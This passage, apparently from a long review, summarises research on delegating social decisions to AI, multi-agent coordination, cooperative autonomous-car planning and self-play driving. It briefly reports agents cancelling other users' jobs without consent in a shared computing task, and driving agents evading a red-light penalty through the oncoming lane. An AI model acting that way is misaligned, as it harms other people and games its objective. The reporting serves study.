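| Both | 5.3% | 5.3% |

Without messages, autobraking raised the share of rounds in which exactly one car gave way from 34.6 to 48.6 per cent, while autosteering cut it to 4.7 per cent.

This is partly because autosteering changes the payoffs. Suppose a clear run is worth 10 points, a player who swerves by hand loses 4 of them, and a crash leaves both players with nothing. This game is Chicken, and players who take turns going straight average 8 points. If autosteering prevents the crash by making both cars swerve, each player loses only 3 points. Going straight then earns you 7 points instead of 6 if the other driver also goes straight, and 10 instead of 6 if the other driver swerves. You no longer have a selfish reason to give way in any single round, although taking turns would still earn both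 of you more than 7 on average. Shirado and colleagues describe the new game as a Prisoner's Dilemma.

However, among pairs who could send messages, players with autosteering earned more than manual drivers, at $0.654 a round compared with $0.558. They even earned more than the players who successfully took turns. Automatic swerving probably took very little time. If it reduced each player's score by 1 point in the example, both would get 9 by going straight, which is better than taking turns. The disappearance of reciprocity in this condition therefore does not show that players were worse off, at least financially. People did care about more than money, since they were more satisfied with partners who gave way to them, whatever they had earned.

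The condition with both systems provides stronger evidence of harm. An automatic swerve carried a larger penalty than a manual one in that condition, so taking turns would have given the best payoff, as in ordinary Chicken. Yet even with messages, people took turns in only 5.3 per cent of rounds. Shirado and colleagues suggest that once the machine guarantees that nobody will crash head-on, people stop seeing the other driver as someone they need to solve a problem with. Drivers with these systems also communicated less. Manual drivers sent at least one message 42.3 per cent of the time, compared with 15.3 per cent with autosteering and 17.7 per cent with both systems.

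The habit lasted for at least a few rounds without autosteering. When the researchers switched it off after the fifth round, players did not give way significantly more often in the next five. This result comes from only 15 pairs and is weak evidence about longer periods. *Realism Drives Interpersonal Reciprocity but Yields to AI-Assisted Egocentrism* (Shirado, Shimizu and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up with 120 pairs, compared robot cars with virtual ones. Driving a physical car encouraged people to communicate and reciprocate, but autosteering had a larger effect in the opposite direction.

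These results are consistent with those of de Melo and colleagues. Programming a vehicle in advance made people decide earlier, while autosteering left the decision in the moment but removed the worst consequence of refusing to yield. Autobraking, like advance programming, gave people longer to consider the other side and made them more considerate. Neither team tested people who program a crash-proof car in advance, who would have time to reflect but little selfish reason to yield.

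### How others treat someone who delegates

A person who delegates to a machine also depends on how other people respond to the machine. Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025), in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, had 2,905 people play five one-shot games in pairs. ChatGPT could make decisions for one member of each pair, but both members received the resulting payoffs. The table combines groups in which ChatGPT took over at random with groups in which the player chose whether to delegate.

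| Choice by the other player | Person decides | ChatGPT decides for the person |
|---|---|---|
| Trusts the partner in a Trust game | 74% | 62% |
| Cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma | 56% | 49% |
| Cooperates in the Stag Hunt | 76% | 70% |
| Picks the most common answer in a matching game | 69% | 60% |

This is the machine penalty again, but here a real person bears the loss. Distrust seems to matter more than it did in the experiments by Karpus and colleagues. Players expected less kindness from ChatGPT, and they cooperated less in the Stag Hunt, where exploiting a cooperative partner gains nothing. Karpus and colleagues found no clear gap in that game, but this sample is much larger. The distrust was mostly misplaced. Petrova (2026) reports in *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* that ChatGPT tended to choose cooperatively, although it rarely picked the expected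 answer in the matching game.

Letting users personalise ChatGPT's decisions with seven questions about their character did not reduce the penalty, but hiding the delegation did. When players couldn't tell whether their partner had delegated, they treated the partner much as they would a person, even though they expected others to delegate. People also delegated slightly more often when nobody would know (41 per cent of decisions, compared with 38). When delegation was visible, players had to state two choices, one for a human decision and one for ChatGPT's. Asking for both may have encouraged them to distinguish between the two when they would not have done so in a single encounter.

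Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, avoided this by giving each player a fixed label, "Human" or "AI", which their opponents saw on screen. People made every decision, and players didn't know their own labels. The 2,234 participants bargained in groups of three over 12 points in each of ten rounds. Any two players could agree on a split and leave the third with nothing.

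In groups with both labels, "AI" players earned an average of £0.725 a round, about 18 per cent less than the £0.879 earned by "Human" players. "AI" players took part in somewhat fewer agreements (83.5 versus 88.2 per cent), but about 71 per cent of the gap came from receiving less in the agreements they joined. When a "Human" player faced one opponent of each kind, the player's first proposal gave less to the "AI" opponent (2.4 points) than to the "Human" one (3.3 points).

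*Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines* (von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis, 2023), which reports an earlier experiment on machine payoffs, suggests that people should treat a machine better if it openly earns money for someone. But when Godazgar and colleagues told some groups that the "AI" players acted for humans, the gap was £0.148, compared with £0.160 when the instructions described the AI as independent. The data don't quite rule out a modest benefit from the description, but they suggest that a bargaining assistant has to overcome a disadvantage before it gains anything for its user.

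### Adviser, coach or delegate

A user can keep more control by asking an AI for help than by handing over the decision. *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) compared three arrangements, all using the same language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. An adviser recommends a move, which the user can change. A coach comments on a move the user has drafted. A delegate makes the move, and the user can't veto it.

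The 243 participants played in groups of three, trading coloured chips that each player valued differently. A player might offer seven red chips for three green ones, and the other two privately accepted or declined. Each group played three games, one with each kind of help, and players could still make any move themselves. Nobody could see whether an opponent had used the AI.

| Kind of help | Would choose it again | Change in group's gains |
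|---|---|---|
| Adviser | 44% | +0.006 |
| Coach | 15% | +0.026 |
| Delegate | 19% | +0.084 |

The remaining 21 per cent wanted no AI. The last column shows gains from trade as a share of the maximum possible, relative to 0.537 in an earlier experiment with people alone. Only the delegate's figure differed significantly from that earlier result, and the difference was no longer significant after a correction for testing three kinds of help (*p* = 0.10). The evidence that people prefer the adviser is much stronger than the evidence that the delegate serves them better.

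Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference to a "human filter". People tend to favor cautious trades that look fair, such as one chip for one chip, and they changed or ignored advice to trade differently. This explanation fits only part of the data, because accepted offers that used the AI were almost equally common with the adviser and the delegate and created about as much value (3.20 and 3.29). The offers people made by themselves differed more, creating 3.11 in delegate games and 2.68 in adviser games.

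The researchers think the delegates' offers improved the trades available to everyone, including players who weren't using the AI. People may also have handed over the difficult turns and kept the ones where they could already see a good trade. Time pressure may have contributed too. Waiting for the model took about ten of the 60 seconds players had per turn, which left users of the adviser and coach less time to think.

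If the benefit to other players is real, a delegate can serve its user well without taking from the others, because better trades leave more to share. But the opponents didn't know when they were dealing with an AI, and the experiments on labels suggest that some of the gains might disappear if they did.

### One agent each, or one for everyone

When each person has an agent, the agents have to deal with each other. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a team of agents, one for each simulated user, with a single coordinator that served all the users. The users had different goals but shared one resource, such as a budget for running AI models overnight or the calendar of a fully booked clinic. No request was hard by itself, so the difficulty lay in deciding whose to put first.

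The table gives results for Claude Opus 5, one of five models in the study, when separate agents could message each other. The first two rows show the value achieved as a percentage of the best possible value. The clinic figures show the share of cases in which an urgent patient got an appointment in time and the displaced patient got a new one.

| Shared resource | Coordinator | One agent per user | One agent per user, with the best remedy |
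|---|---|---|---|
| Overnight computing budget | 64% | 30% | Better than the coordinator with 4 or 8 users |
| Queue for merging code before a release | 92% | 81% | 97% |
| Clinic calendar | 84.3% | 70.5% | 95.3% |

In a fourth setting, agents arranged group meals and trips. One user made a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish, and the coordinator honored it about twice as often as the teams did.

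The teams failed in different ways. In the computing task, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66 per cent in teams of four to 10 per cent in teams of sixteen. In the clinic, Opus 5's agents often offered an urgent patient a later day instead of moving a routine appointment. In the group orders, someone nearly always sent the special request to the agent that placed the order, but it arrived before that agent ordered in only 47 to 67 per cent of cases, depending on the model.

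These problems had fairly simple remedies. For the computing budget, the researchers added a lead agent and told it to rank jobs by value. They gave the clinic's agents firmer booking rules. For group orders, they used software to block the checkout until the agent had read its messages. This corrected 73.1 per cent of the orders that Opus 5 teams had got wrong, whereas simply rerunning those orders corrected 45.5 per cent.

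Paliskara and colleagues did not isolate the effect of loyalty to one user, because the coordinator could also see everyone's requests and had the authority to act on them. Most of these remedies kept a separate agent for each user, yet the teams matched or outperformed the coordinator in three of the four settings. Much of the loss therefore seems to have come from poor organisation, which a developer can fix without making the agents impartial.

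A high group score can also hide bad treatment of individuals. In the computing task, agents running GPT and Qwen models cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same task without it, but a user whose job was cancelled might reasonably prefer the lower score.

### Whom should a delegate serve?

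These results bear on a choice every developer of a delegate has to make, which is whether it should pursue only its user's interests or also give some weight to other people's. (The formulas for doing this in a car belong to the next section.)

There are good reasons for an assistant to be loyal to its user. Someone who pays for a negotiator expects it to seek the best price. An assistant that quietly concedes something to be fair to the seller is giving away the user's money, and the user may never find out. Loyalty is also easier to check, because the user can compare the result with what they asked for, while people haven't agreed on how much a stranger's interests should count. And if other people already offer less to anyone represented by an AI, an accommodating assistant would leave its user even worse off.

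But if everyone chooses a delegate that serves only its own user, everyone may end up worse off. When two delegates meet in a Prisoner's Dilemma, both users do better if both delegates are considerate than if both are selfish, but a user does best by having the only selfish delegate. Choosing a delegate is then a Prisoner's Dilemma too. Surveys about self-driving cars show the same temptation. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Moral Science Behind Self-Driving Cars* describes one in which 76 per cent of participants thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its single passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Participants were less approving when asked whether they would buy or ride in such a car, and they preferred one that protected them.

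Loyalty to the user and consideration for others also conflict less than they seem to. De Melo and colleagues found that people choose more cooperatively when they set a rule in advance, so a delegate that gives others some weight may be doing what its user would want on reflection. The developer can check by asking the user beforehand. How much weight others should get may also depend on the task. A buyer's assistant can reasonably put the buyer first when haggling over a price, as long as it doesn't lie, because the seller can refuse. That reasoning doesn't extend to an assistant booking appointments at a full clinic, because the patients left without one have no chance to refuse.

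For shared resources, the evidence favors a delegate that is loyal to its user but has to follow common rules, such as reading other agents' messages before committing and leaving other users' jobs alone. A user gives up little by accepting a rule that also binds everyone else's delegate, but a user who alone chooses a considerate delegate may lose out. Common rules need someone with the authority to set them. A clinic or an employer has that authority, but there may be nobody in charge of agents that meet on the open internet.

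## Building a car that coordinates with human drivers

An automated car's planner, the software that decides whether to go or yield, has to make that choice several times a second. In the obvious design, the planner predicts where every other road user will be over the next few seconds, then searches for a path that avoids those places. This works well on an open road, where other drivers would do much the same whatever the car did, but badly when their movements depend on the car's, as they do in most encounters that call for cooperation.

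### Predicting first, planning second

Suppose a car is waiting to join a busy highway where vehicles pass two seconds apart, and it needs a gap of three seconds. If the planner assumes that everyone will hold their speed, no gap will be long enough, and the only safe plan is to stay on the ramp. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem. A more accurate forecast doesn't solve it, since the drivers may well hold their speed for as long as the car stays put. A human driver would signal and start to move over, and eventually somebody would slow down.

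Fang and colleagues recorded what looks like a real case while testing their own planner. Two automated cars running a start-up's commercial software met a human-driven car at an intersection without traffic lights. All three sped up for about eight seconds, then braked hard when they got close. The person drove off first, and the automated cars stood still until their safety drivers took over, about 24 and 35 seconds into the run. A single run can't show how often this happens, or whether the software froze for the reason given above.

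The same design can also make a car too bold. *Uncertainty-Aware Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving in Mixed Traffic Environment* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a car that plans on the assumption that its neighbour will stay in lane. The neighbour changes lanes, and the car, still relying on that forecast, hits it. The paper's planner therefore measures each forecast's uncertainty by its entropy, −Σ *p* ln *p*. A forecast of 90 per cent "stays in lane" and 10 per cent "changes lanes" has an entropy of 0.33, and an even split has 0.69. The planner gives nearby vehicles more weight, considers a wider range of behaviour when uncertainty is high, and judges each action by the worst average result within that range.

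In simulated traffic, this made driving safer and smoother without slowing it down. But the forecast still doesn't depend on what the car is about to do, so the planner can't predict that moving over would open a gap.

### Planning around the other driver's reply

Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, replaced the fixed forecast with a model of how the driver would respond to each thing the car might do. They first estimated a reward function for drivers from examples of human driving. If *c* is the car's plan and *h* is the driver's, the planner then solves two problems, one inside the other:

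reply(*c*) = the *h* that maximises R<sub>driver</sub>(*c*, *h*)

best plan = the *c* that maximises R<sub>car</sub>(*c*, reply(*c*))

The invented figures below apply this to the highway ramp. They show losses in seconds, counting hard braking as lost time.

| Car's plan | Driver's loss from holding speed | Driver's loss from easing off | Predicted reply | Car's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait on the ramp | 0 | 2 | Holds speed | 8 |
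| Start to move over | 6 | 2 | Eases off | 1 |

The planner moves over because it predicts that the driver will slow down in response. If it used a fixed forecast that the driver will hold speed, it would predict a near miss, which might count as a loss of 100 seconds, and it would wait. In practice a car can choose among countless paths, so Sadigh and colleagues' planner calculates how a small change in its own path would change the driver's best response, and keeps adjusting the path to improve the outcome. It carries out only the first moment of the plan before recalculating.

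The researchers tested the method with a small group of people in a driving simulator, giving the car goals such as making the driver slow down, change lanes or go first at an intersection. People mostly responded as intended. To get the person to cross first, the car backed up slightly, a signal that nobody had programmed. This shows that a planner can influence people by predicting how they will respond, although drivers in a simulator don't risk a real crash.

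The method assumes that the driver notices the car and responds sensibly. Suppose the driver on the highway fails to do so with probability *q*. The car then loses (1 − *q*) + 100*q* seconds on average by moving over, which is less than the 8 seconds it loses by waiting only if *q* is below about 7 per cent. Underestimating *q* can make the car force its way in, and overestimating it can make the car freeze again. Knowing something about the particular driver would help the planner estimate *q*.

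### How much another driver cares

Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, estimate a driver's willingness to help others from how the driver moves. They borrow a measure from psychology called social value orientation, which expresses the balance between one's own reward and another person's as an angle, *φ*:

utility = cos(*φ*) × (own reward) + sin(*φ*) × (other's reward)

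Suppose a car is waiting to turn left across the path of an oncoming driver. The driver would lose 4 seconds by slowing to let the car turn, while the car would lose 12 seconds if the driver kept going. If we count lost seconds as negative rewards, the driver has the following utilities.

| Type of driver | Angle | Utility of keeping going | Utility of yielding | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | 90° | −12 | 0 | Yields |
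| Prosocial | 45° | −8.5 | −2.8 | Yields |
| Egoistic | 0° | 0 | −4 | Keeps going |
| Competitive | −45° | 8.5 | −2.8 | Keeps going |

The tangent of the angle is how much the driver values a second of another person's time relative to a second of their own. Yielding is worthwhile here when that value is at least 4/12, or one third, which corresponds to an angle of about 18 degrees.

To estimate the angle, the planner predicts a path for each candidate value and compares it with the path the driver actually takes. One of Schwarting and colleagues' two methods scores each candidate with a bell-shaped curve, so a candidate quickly becomes less plausible as its error grows. Suppose the prosocial prediction is 1 metre off, the egoistic one is 3 metres off, and the curve has a standard deviation of 2 metres. If both types seemed equally likely beforehand, the driver is now about 73 per cent likely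 to be prosocial. The planner repeats the calculation as the driver moves, so even light, early braking can show that it is safe to turn.

Schwarting and colleagues tested the predictions on 92 recorded merges on US Highway 101. Compared with a model that considers each driver alone, modelling the merge as a game between purely egoistic drivers reduced the squared error in position by 5 per cent. Giving each driver the best fixed angle reduced it by 18 per cent, and updating the angle during the merge reduced it by 25 per cent, the headline result. Most of that improvement came from allowing for drivers who aren't purely selfish, and less came from tracking changes in their attitude. Because the error is squared, a 25 per cent reduction means the typical error in metres fell by only about 13 per cent.

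They also found that merging drivers were more competitive than drivers already in the lane, though this may have little to do with character. A driver whose lane is about to end has more to lose by waiting, and unless the reward function fully captures that, the estimated angle will make the driver seem more competitive.

The formula can also set the behavior of the car itself, but somebody has to choose the angle, which determines how much the car weighs other drivers' interests against its passenger's. At 45 degrees, the car gives up one second of its passenger's time whenever that saves another driver more than one. Schwarting and colleagues suggest a prosocial angle for a cooperative car, perhaps with a more competitive one during merges, where people expect it. They value predictability as much as kindness. They cite an analysis of crashes involving automated vehicles in California,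 in which human drivers had rear-ended the automated car in 57 per cent of cases, often after it did something they had not anticipated.

### A whole intersection at once

With several cars, the planner also has to settle which of many possible orders everyone will follow. Fang and colleagues do this with a potential game, in which a single total for the whole intersection rises or falls with each car's own utility. They give car *i* the utility

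*u*<sub>*i*</sub> = *s*<sub>*i*</sub> + Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *g*<sub>*ij*</sub>,

where *s*<sub>*i*</sub> covers the car's own progress and comfort, and *g*<sub>*ij*</sub> measures how far apart in time cars *i* and *j* will reach the point where their paths cross. Each pair shares the same *g*, and the total counts it once. If a car gains 3 points by speeding up but reduces its separation from another car by 5, its utility and the total both fall by 2. At the plan with the highest total, no car can therefore gain by changing its own part, so the plan is an equilibrium. Cars that all calculate the same total will also choose the same equilibrium (barring ties), which gives them a convention.

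Human drivers don't calculate the total, so the planner keeps revising two weights for each driver, one on *s* and one on *g*. If a driver slows down less than expected, the planner raises the weight on that driver's own progress and plans to let them go first. It also gives more influence to the cars that make the most difference, such as one already in the middle of the intersection.

In simulations where three-eighths of the vehicles were automated, every vehicle got through within 40 seconds without a collision in 93 per cent of trials. Without the two kinds of adjustment, this fell to 79 per cent. When simulated human drivers were present, the new planner had collisions in at most 1 per cent of trials, compared with 9 to 18 per cent for another game-based planner that assumes everyone will cooperate. The simulated drivers were aggressive, normal or conservative, three types that Fang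 and colleagues had fitted to recordings from an intersection in Shanghai.

The field test combined two or three real automated cars with several virtual drivers on the same digital map. In one run, a virtual driver kept accelerating when the plan required it to wait, and the planner slowed a real car to let it through. A person driving another car received recommended speeds by radio and could ignore them. The driver considered accelerating but saw several vehicles approaching fast and followed the recommendation.

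The test shows that the planner can run on real cars, updating its decisions ten times a second. The test is weaker evidence that the planner would work in ordinary traffic, because the vehicles shared their positions and speeds by radio and nearly all the drivers who might have misbehaved were simulated.

### Driving against copies

The methods described so far rely on a model of human drivers that someone has to design or fit, but self-play doesn't need one. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a driving agent in a simulator called Gigaflow, without any recordings of people. The full training run covered 1.6 billion kilometres, or about 9,500 years of driving, in less than ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors.

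In Gigaflow, a single neural network controlled every car, truck, cyclist and pedestrian, with up to 150 of them in each simulated world. The reward encouraged agents to reach a destination and vehicles to keep to their lanes, and it penalized collisions, running red lights or stop signs, and harsh acceleration. Each agent received its own random weights on these aims, so some drove cautiously, others tended to run traffic lights, and a few drove against the traffic. No agent could see another's weights or destination, so each had to cope with many kinds of unfamiliar road users. The simulator also stretched and flipped its eight maps, so training varied the roads as well as the road users, much like varying both the kitchen and the partner in a cooperative cooking game.

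The agents learned to take turns where several lanes narrowed to one, but did so reliably only after about 90 million kilometres. The finished agent beat the best specialised programs on three independent driving benchmarks without training on any of them. On the Waymax benchmark, which builds its scenarios from recorded traffic, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues judged that only five of these collisions were both avoidable and the agent's fault.

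In a separate long simulation, the agent averaged more than 3 million kilometres between incidents. Human drivers in the United States average about 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash, but this is a poor comparison because all the other vehicles in the simulation ran the same network with settings that put safety first. Like the near-perfect scores of self-play agents in Hanabi, the result was achieved with copies of the agent.

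The benchmarks are a better test because the other vehicles were not copies, though they weren't driven by people either. Most followed fixed rules for keeping their distance, and in Waymax they also followed paths that human drivers had taken. A vehicle that brakes by rule when something pulls in front of it is easier to coordinate with than a human driver, who may close the gap instead.

Later work fills in parts that Gigaflow simplified. *SHRED* (2026) gives cars, cyclists and pedestrians their own dynamics and rewards, whereas Gigaflow modelled them all with vehicle dynamics. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) trains agents that drive from camera images instead of a list of objects, and reports leading results on the HUGSIM benchmark without using any human paths.

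### Why self-play failed in kitchens but not on roads

Self-play agents in Overcooked collided with people and ignored half the pots. Driving should suit self-play better, because law and road design settle many choices that are arbitrary in a kitchen. An agent in a shared corridor can learn to go round in either direction, whereas a driving agent's map shows which way each lane runs, and Gigaflow's reward favors following it. Collisions are also bad for both sides, so an agent that practises with reckless partners has a strong reason to leave room for whatever the other driver does.

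This explanation implies that self-play should go wrong wherever the developer leaves out a rule. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) provide a test in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*. They tried to reproduce Gigaflow's approach on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to use the result on a real car. Their reward had no penalty for crossing the lines where a side road meets a main road, because drivers have to stop at those lines only if someone is coming.

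They then set up 63 encounters in which a car on a main road and a car on a side road would collide if neither slowed down. None of the cars collided, but the car on the main road gave way in 59 per cent of cases, even though it had priority. Hiding the lines from the agents changed the outcome in only one encounter, so the agents had evidently found another way to decide who went first. Their method worked every time an agent met a copy of itself, but a person on the main road would expect the other car to wait.

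The agents were similarly unreliable around pedestrians. They let a moving pedestrian cross a crosswalk in 85 per cent of cases, mostly by driving behind the person, but stopped for one waiting at the roadside in only 39 per cent. Even a rule in the reward could fail if it was poorly specified. The penalty for running a red light applied to a line across the car's own lane, and the agents sometimes drove around the line through the oncoming lane. In other runs, an agent pulled out to overtake, met an oncoming car and stopped, and both cars then waited indefinitely.

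Sisask and colleagues' networks were about a tenth the size of Gigaflow's and collided more often on Waymax (2.2 per cent for the better one, compared with 0.43 per cent), so some of their problems may come from the agents being less capable. Size is unlikely to explain the priority results, though, because the agents avoided every collision in those tests and had no incentive to obey the line. Gigaflow's agent, by contrast, committed almost no stop-sign violations in the CARLA benchmark. The comparison is imperfect because Sisask and colleagues found the description of Gigaflow's stop-line penalty inconsistent.

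Self-play probably works better for driving than for cooking, but partly because developers can write the main conventions of driving into the reward. Some of the apparent difference also comes from the driving agents facing easier tests. Researchers tested the cooking agents with live people, who exposed the failures, while none of these driving results involved a human driver who could react.

### Half an hour of human driving

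Courtesy is harder to write into a reward than a red light. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, use recordings to supply what the reward leaves out. They first train a program to imitate a small sample of human driving and freeze it. They then train a new agent by self-play and penalise it for straying from the imitation. Training minimises

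*L* = *L*<sub>self-play</sub> + *λ* × average of *D*(*τ* ‖ *π*).

The first term is the usual self-play objective, and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. In any situation, *τ* gives the imitation program's probability for each action and *π* gives the agent's. The gap between them is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

*D*(*τ* ‖ *π*) = Σ<sub>*a*</sub> *τ*(*a*) ln[*τ*(*a*)/*π*(*a*)].

Suppose that at a certain junction the imitation program yields 90 per cent of the time. An agent that yields 80 per cent of the time has a divergence of 0.04, while one that yields 10 per cent of the time has a divergence of 1.76. The agent can therefore depart a little from human habits with almost no penalty, but it needs a good reason to do the opposite of what people do. The divergence is averaged over the situations the agent gets into, including those missing from the recordings.

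Apart from the penalty, the agent's reward was 1 for reaching its destination and −1 for colliding or leaving the road. Cornelisse and colleagues tested the agents in 10,000 new scenarios where the other road users replayed recorded human movements.

| Training | Human driving used | At-fault collisions | Left the road | Reached the goal without colliding or leaving the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
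| Self-play alone | None | 2.1% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| Self-play with penalty | 10 minutes | 1.4% | 1.4% | 94.1% |
| Self-play with penalty | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
| Self-play with penalty | 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.2% | 97.3% |
| Imitation | 52 days | 1.6% | 1.1% | 65.4% |

Training agents with a penalty based on half an hour of recorded human driving cut at-fault collisions by two-thirds. The remaining collisions also tended to be milder. Of these agents' at-fault collisions, 2 per cent involved a change in speed of more than 15 miles per hour, compared with 23 per cent for agents trained without human data. But the agents trained with the penalty left the road more often, so the share of fully successful trips hardly changed.

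The agents with the penalty also took much longer, at 64 time steps per trip instead of 38. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives more weight to early rewards than late ones, which encourages an agent to rush. People are usually content to arrive on time. Cornelisse and colleagues observed that the agents with the penalty kept longer gaps, cut in less and yielded more at intersections. Some of the improvement in safety may come from driving more slowly, although driving more slowly is part of driving like a person.

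The self-play agent in this comparison is also a weak baseline, since its reward contained no traffic rules. The experiment shows that a small amount of human data can replace some hand-written rules, but it didn't test how much the same data would add to an agent like Gigaflow's, which already had such rules.

The test is also limited because replayed drivers can't respond. Agents that Cornelisse and colleagues trained directly against the replays did best on the replay test, with at-fault collisions in only 0.2 to 0.3 per cent of scenarios. But having learned to drive among people who never react, they collided more when they drove among copies of themselves. In the 200 most difficult interactive scenarios, agents trained by self-play with the penalty had at-fault collisions in 2.1 to 2.8 per cent of cases, though some replayed drivers cut in so abruptly that hardly any response could have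 helped.

Developers disagree about how closely an agent should follow human driving. *SPACeR* (2025) treats divergence from people as one of the main obstacles to using self-play on real roads, and rewards agents for resembling a large model of human driving. *TerraZero* (2026) argues that such penalties tie the agent to the recorded data and limit its exploration. This objection has some merit, because recordings contain few emergencies, and a program that imitates them may be of little help in one. An early version of the method also led to more collisions. In *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning* (2024), agents with a similar penalty averaged a collision rate of 5.0 per cent over ten training runs, compared with 3.3 per cent for plain self-play.

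The newer results answer part of the objection. The agents substantially outperformed the imitation programs they were penalized for straying from, so the penalty did not stop them from correcting bad driving. They also had about 140 times as much simulated practice as the 2024 agents.

### Simulated drivers as partners and as yardsticks

All these tests depend on the programs that simulate people. In an April 2026 survey of the field, Rahmani and colleagues criticise popular traffic simulators for relying on simple rules or replayed recordings. Rules can reproduce overall patterns such as congestion, but they miss much of how individual drivers differ and adapt to each other.

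Some of the alternatives the survey describes learn one driver's behavior and treat everyone else as part of the surroundings, while others model how several road users affect each other. A third group uses theories of attention and risk perception, which may help in situations that the recordings don't cover. Rahmani and colleagues also distinguish programs that produce a whole path in advance from those that choose again at every step. A developer who wants to study cooperation needs the second kind, because only those programs can brake when the car under test does something unexpected.

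In June 2026, the robotaxi operator Waymo introduced ReD (short for Reference Driver), a virtual driver it developed with Delft University of Technology. Most human proxies simulate the people around the car, but ReD takes the place of the car itself, so that engineers can compare the software's response to a dangerous situation with that of a careful and competent person.

According to Waymo (2026), ReD models driving as an effort to minimise surprise. It estimates what other road users intend, updates those estimates as the situation develops, and chooses whether to brake, swerve or do both. It can also slow down early to avoid a conflict. Waymo's older NIEON model, which represents an unimpaired driver with eyes on the road, focuses on when a person would react.

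Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026), in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, used NIEON in simulations of reconstructed fatal crashes. In the 16 conflicts that arose, Waymo's software reduced the risk of serious injury by 93 per cent and NIEON by 84 per cent. NIEON represents an attentive driver, which is a demanding standard because many real drivers are tired or distracted. But the comparison covers only the last moments before a crash, and a car that is excellent at avoiding collisions can still confuse other drivers at a four-way stop. Waymo says it could extend ReD to ordinary interactions between road users.

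### Signals between cars and people

Human drivers also settle encounters by signalling. Indicators, flashing headlights and messages on an automated car's external display are what game theorists call cheap talk. Edging forward is a stronger signal because it puts the car partly in the disputed space, which makes backing down more awkward and gives the other driver something to respond to.

Cheap talk can still be believable when both sides want to avoid a crash. In the earlier example of two cars and a single lane, a driver who means to go has no reason to signal "I'll wait", since that would invite the other to go too, and a driver who means to wait has no reason to signal "I'm going", since both would then wait and lose time. But both drivers may signal "I'm going" at once, or both may offer to wait.

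The signal also has to be very reliable, because a driver in that example should go only when about 99 per cent sure that the other will wait. If a car displays a message that it will wait, and does so 95 per cent of the time, a driver who goes loses 50 seconds on average, while one who waits loses less than 10. Early braking is more convincing because it also makes room.

In the robot-car experiment by Shirado and colleagues, messages increased turn-taking among people who steered by hand but not among those with automatic steering. The messages therefore helped only drivers who already had a reason to give way. People sent these messages to a partner they met repeatedly, so a display on a passing robotaxi could have quite a different effect.

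A clear signal that a cautious car will yield may also make the car easier to exploit. *Deviant Behavior of Pedestrians* assumes that people break a social rule when they gain more than they lose by it, and a display that announces well in advance that the car will stop makes stepping out less risky. A developer could reduce the temptation to step out by lighting the display only once the car has begun to brake for someone.

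## How a few cooperative vehicles change traffic

A car that handles every encounter well can still spend an hour in a traffic jam, because congestion depends on hundreds of drivers who mostly never interact. Smooth traffic is a public good: everyone on the road benefits from it, whether or not they helped to produce it. A driver who keeps a steady speed in heavy traffic mainly helps the drivers behind, who may not notice.

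### Jams without a cause

In dense traffic, cars often slow to a crawl and speed up again even with no accident or roadworks ahead. These stop-and-go waves grow from small overreactions. Suppose one driver slows by 1 km/h, and each driver behind slows by 10 per cent more than the car in front. The twentieth follower slows by almost 7 km/h and the fortieth by 45 km/h, which in heavy traffic can mean stopping. Cars keep leaving the front of the jam and joining the back, so the wave travels backwards along the road.

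A car can break this chain by holding a steady speed. If the car ahead alternates between 10 seconds at 10 metres per second and 10 seconds at 5, you can cover the same distance in the same time at a steady 7.5 metres per second. The gap in front of you grows by 25 metres and then shrinks by 25, and the cars behind you follow a vehicle that never brakes.

Driving steadily also saves you fuel, so it isn't a pure sacrifice, as cooperating in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma is. But it takes attention, most of the benefit goes to other people, and on a road with several lanes somebody may move into the gap ahead of you.

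### One controlled car on a ring

Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017), in *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, tested this with 21 or 22 cars on a circular single-lane track 260 metres long. They told the drivers to follow the car ahead without passing it and to catch up whenever a gap opened, so that nobody would smooth the traffic on purpose. Stop-and-go waves appeared in all three runs, after 55 to 161 seconds. The researchers then changed how one car drove.

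| Who set the car's speed | Hard braking per vehicle-km | Fuel, litres per 100 km | Cars passing per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, with a target speed chosen by the researchers | 8.58 to 0.12 | 24.6 to 14.1 | 1,827 to 2,085 |
| A trained driver | 9.50 to 2.27 | 21.8 to 17.0 | 1,828 to 2,008 |
| Software that estimated the average speed itself | 9.66 to 2.47 | 29.0 to 20.9 | 1,755 to 1,711 |

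In the first run, the car drove at the target speed when it had enough room, slowed towards the speed of the car ahead as the gap shrank, and stopped if it got too close. A target of 6.5 metres per second weakened the wave, and 7.5 almost eliminated it. The wave returned at 8, which was slightly faster than the traffic could flow. It also returned when the researchers switched the software off, which is good evidence that the controlled car, rather than a change in the other drivers, had smoothed the traffic.

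The software in the third run needed no outside help. It averaged the car's own speed over the previous 38 seconds, about one lap, and used this average, *U*, to set a target speed in metres per second:

target = *U* + min(max((gap − 7)/23, 0), 1)

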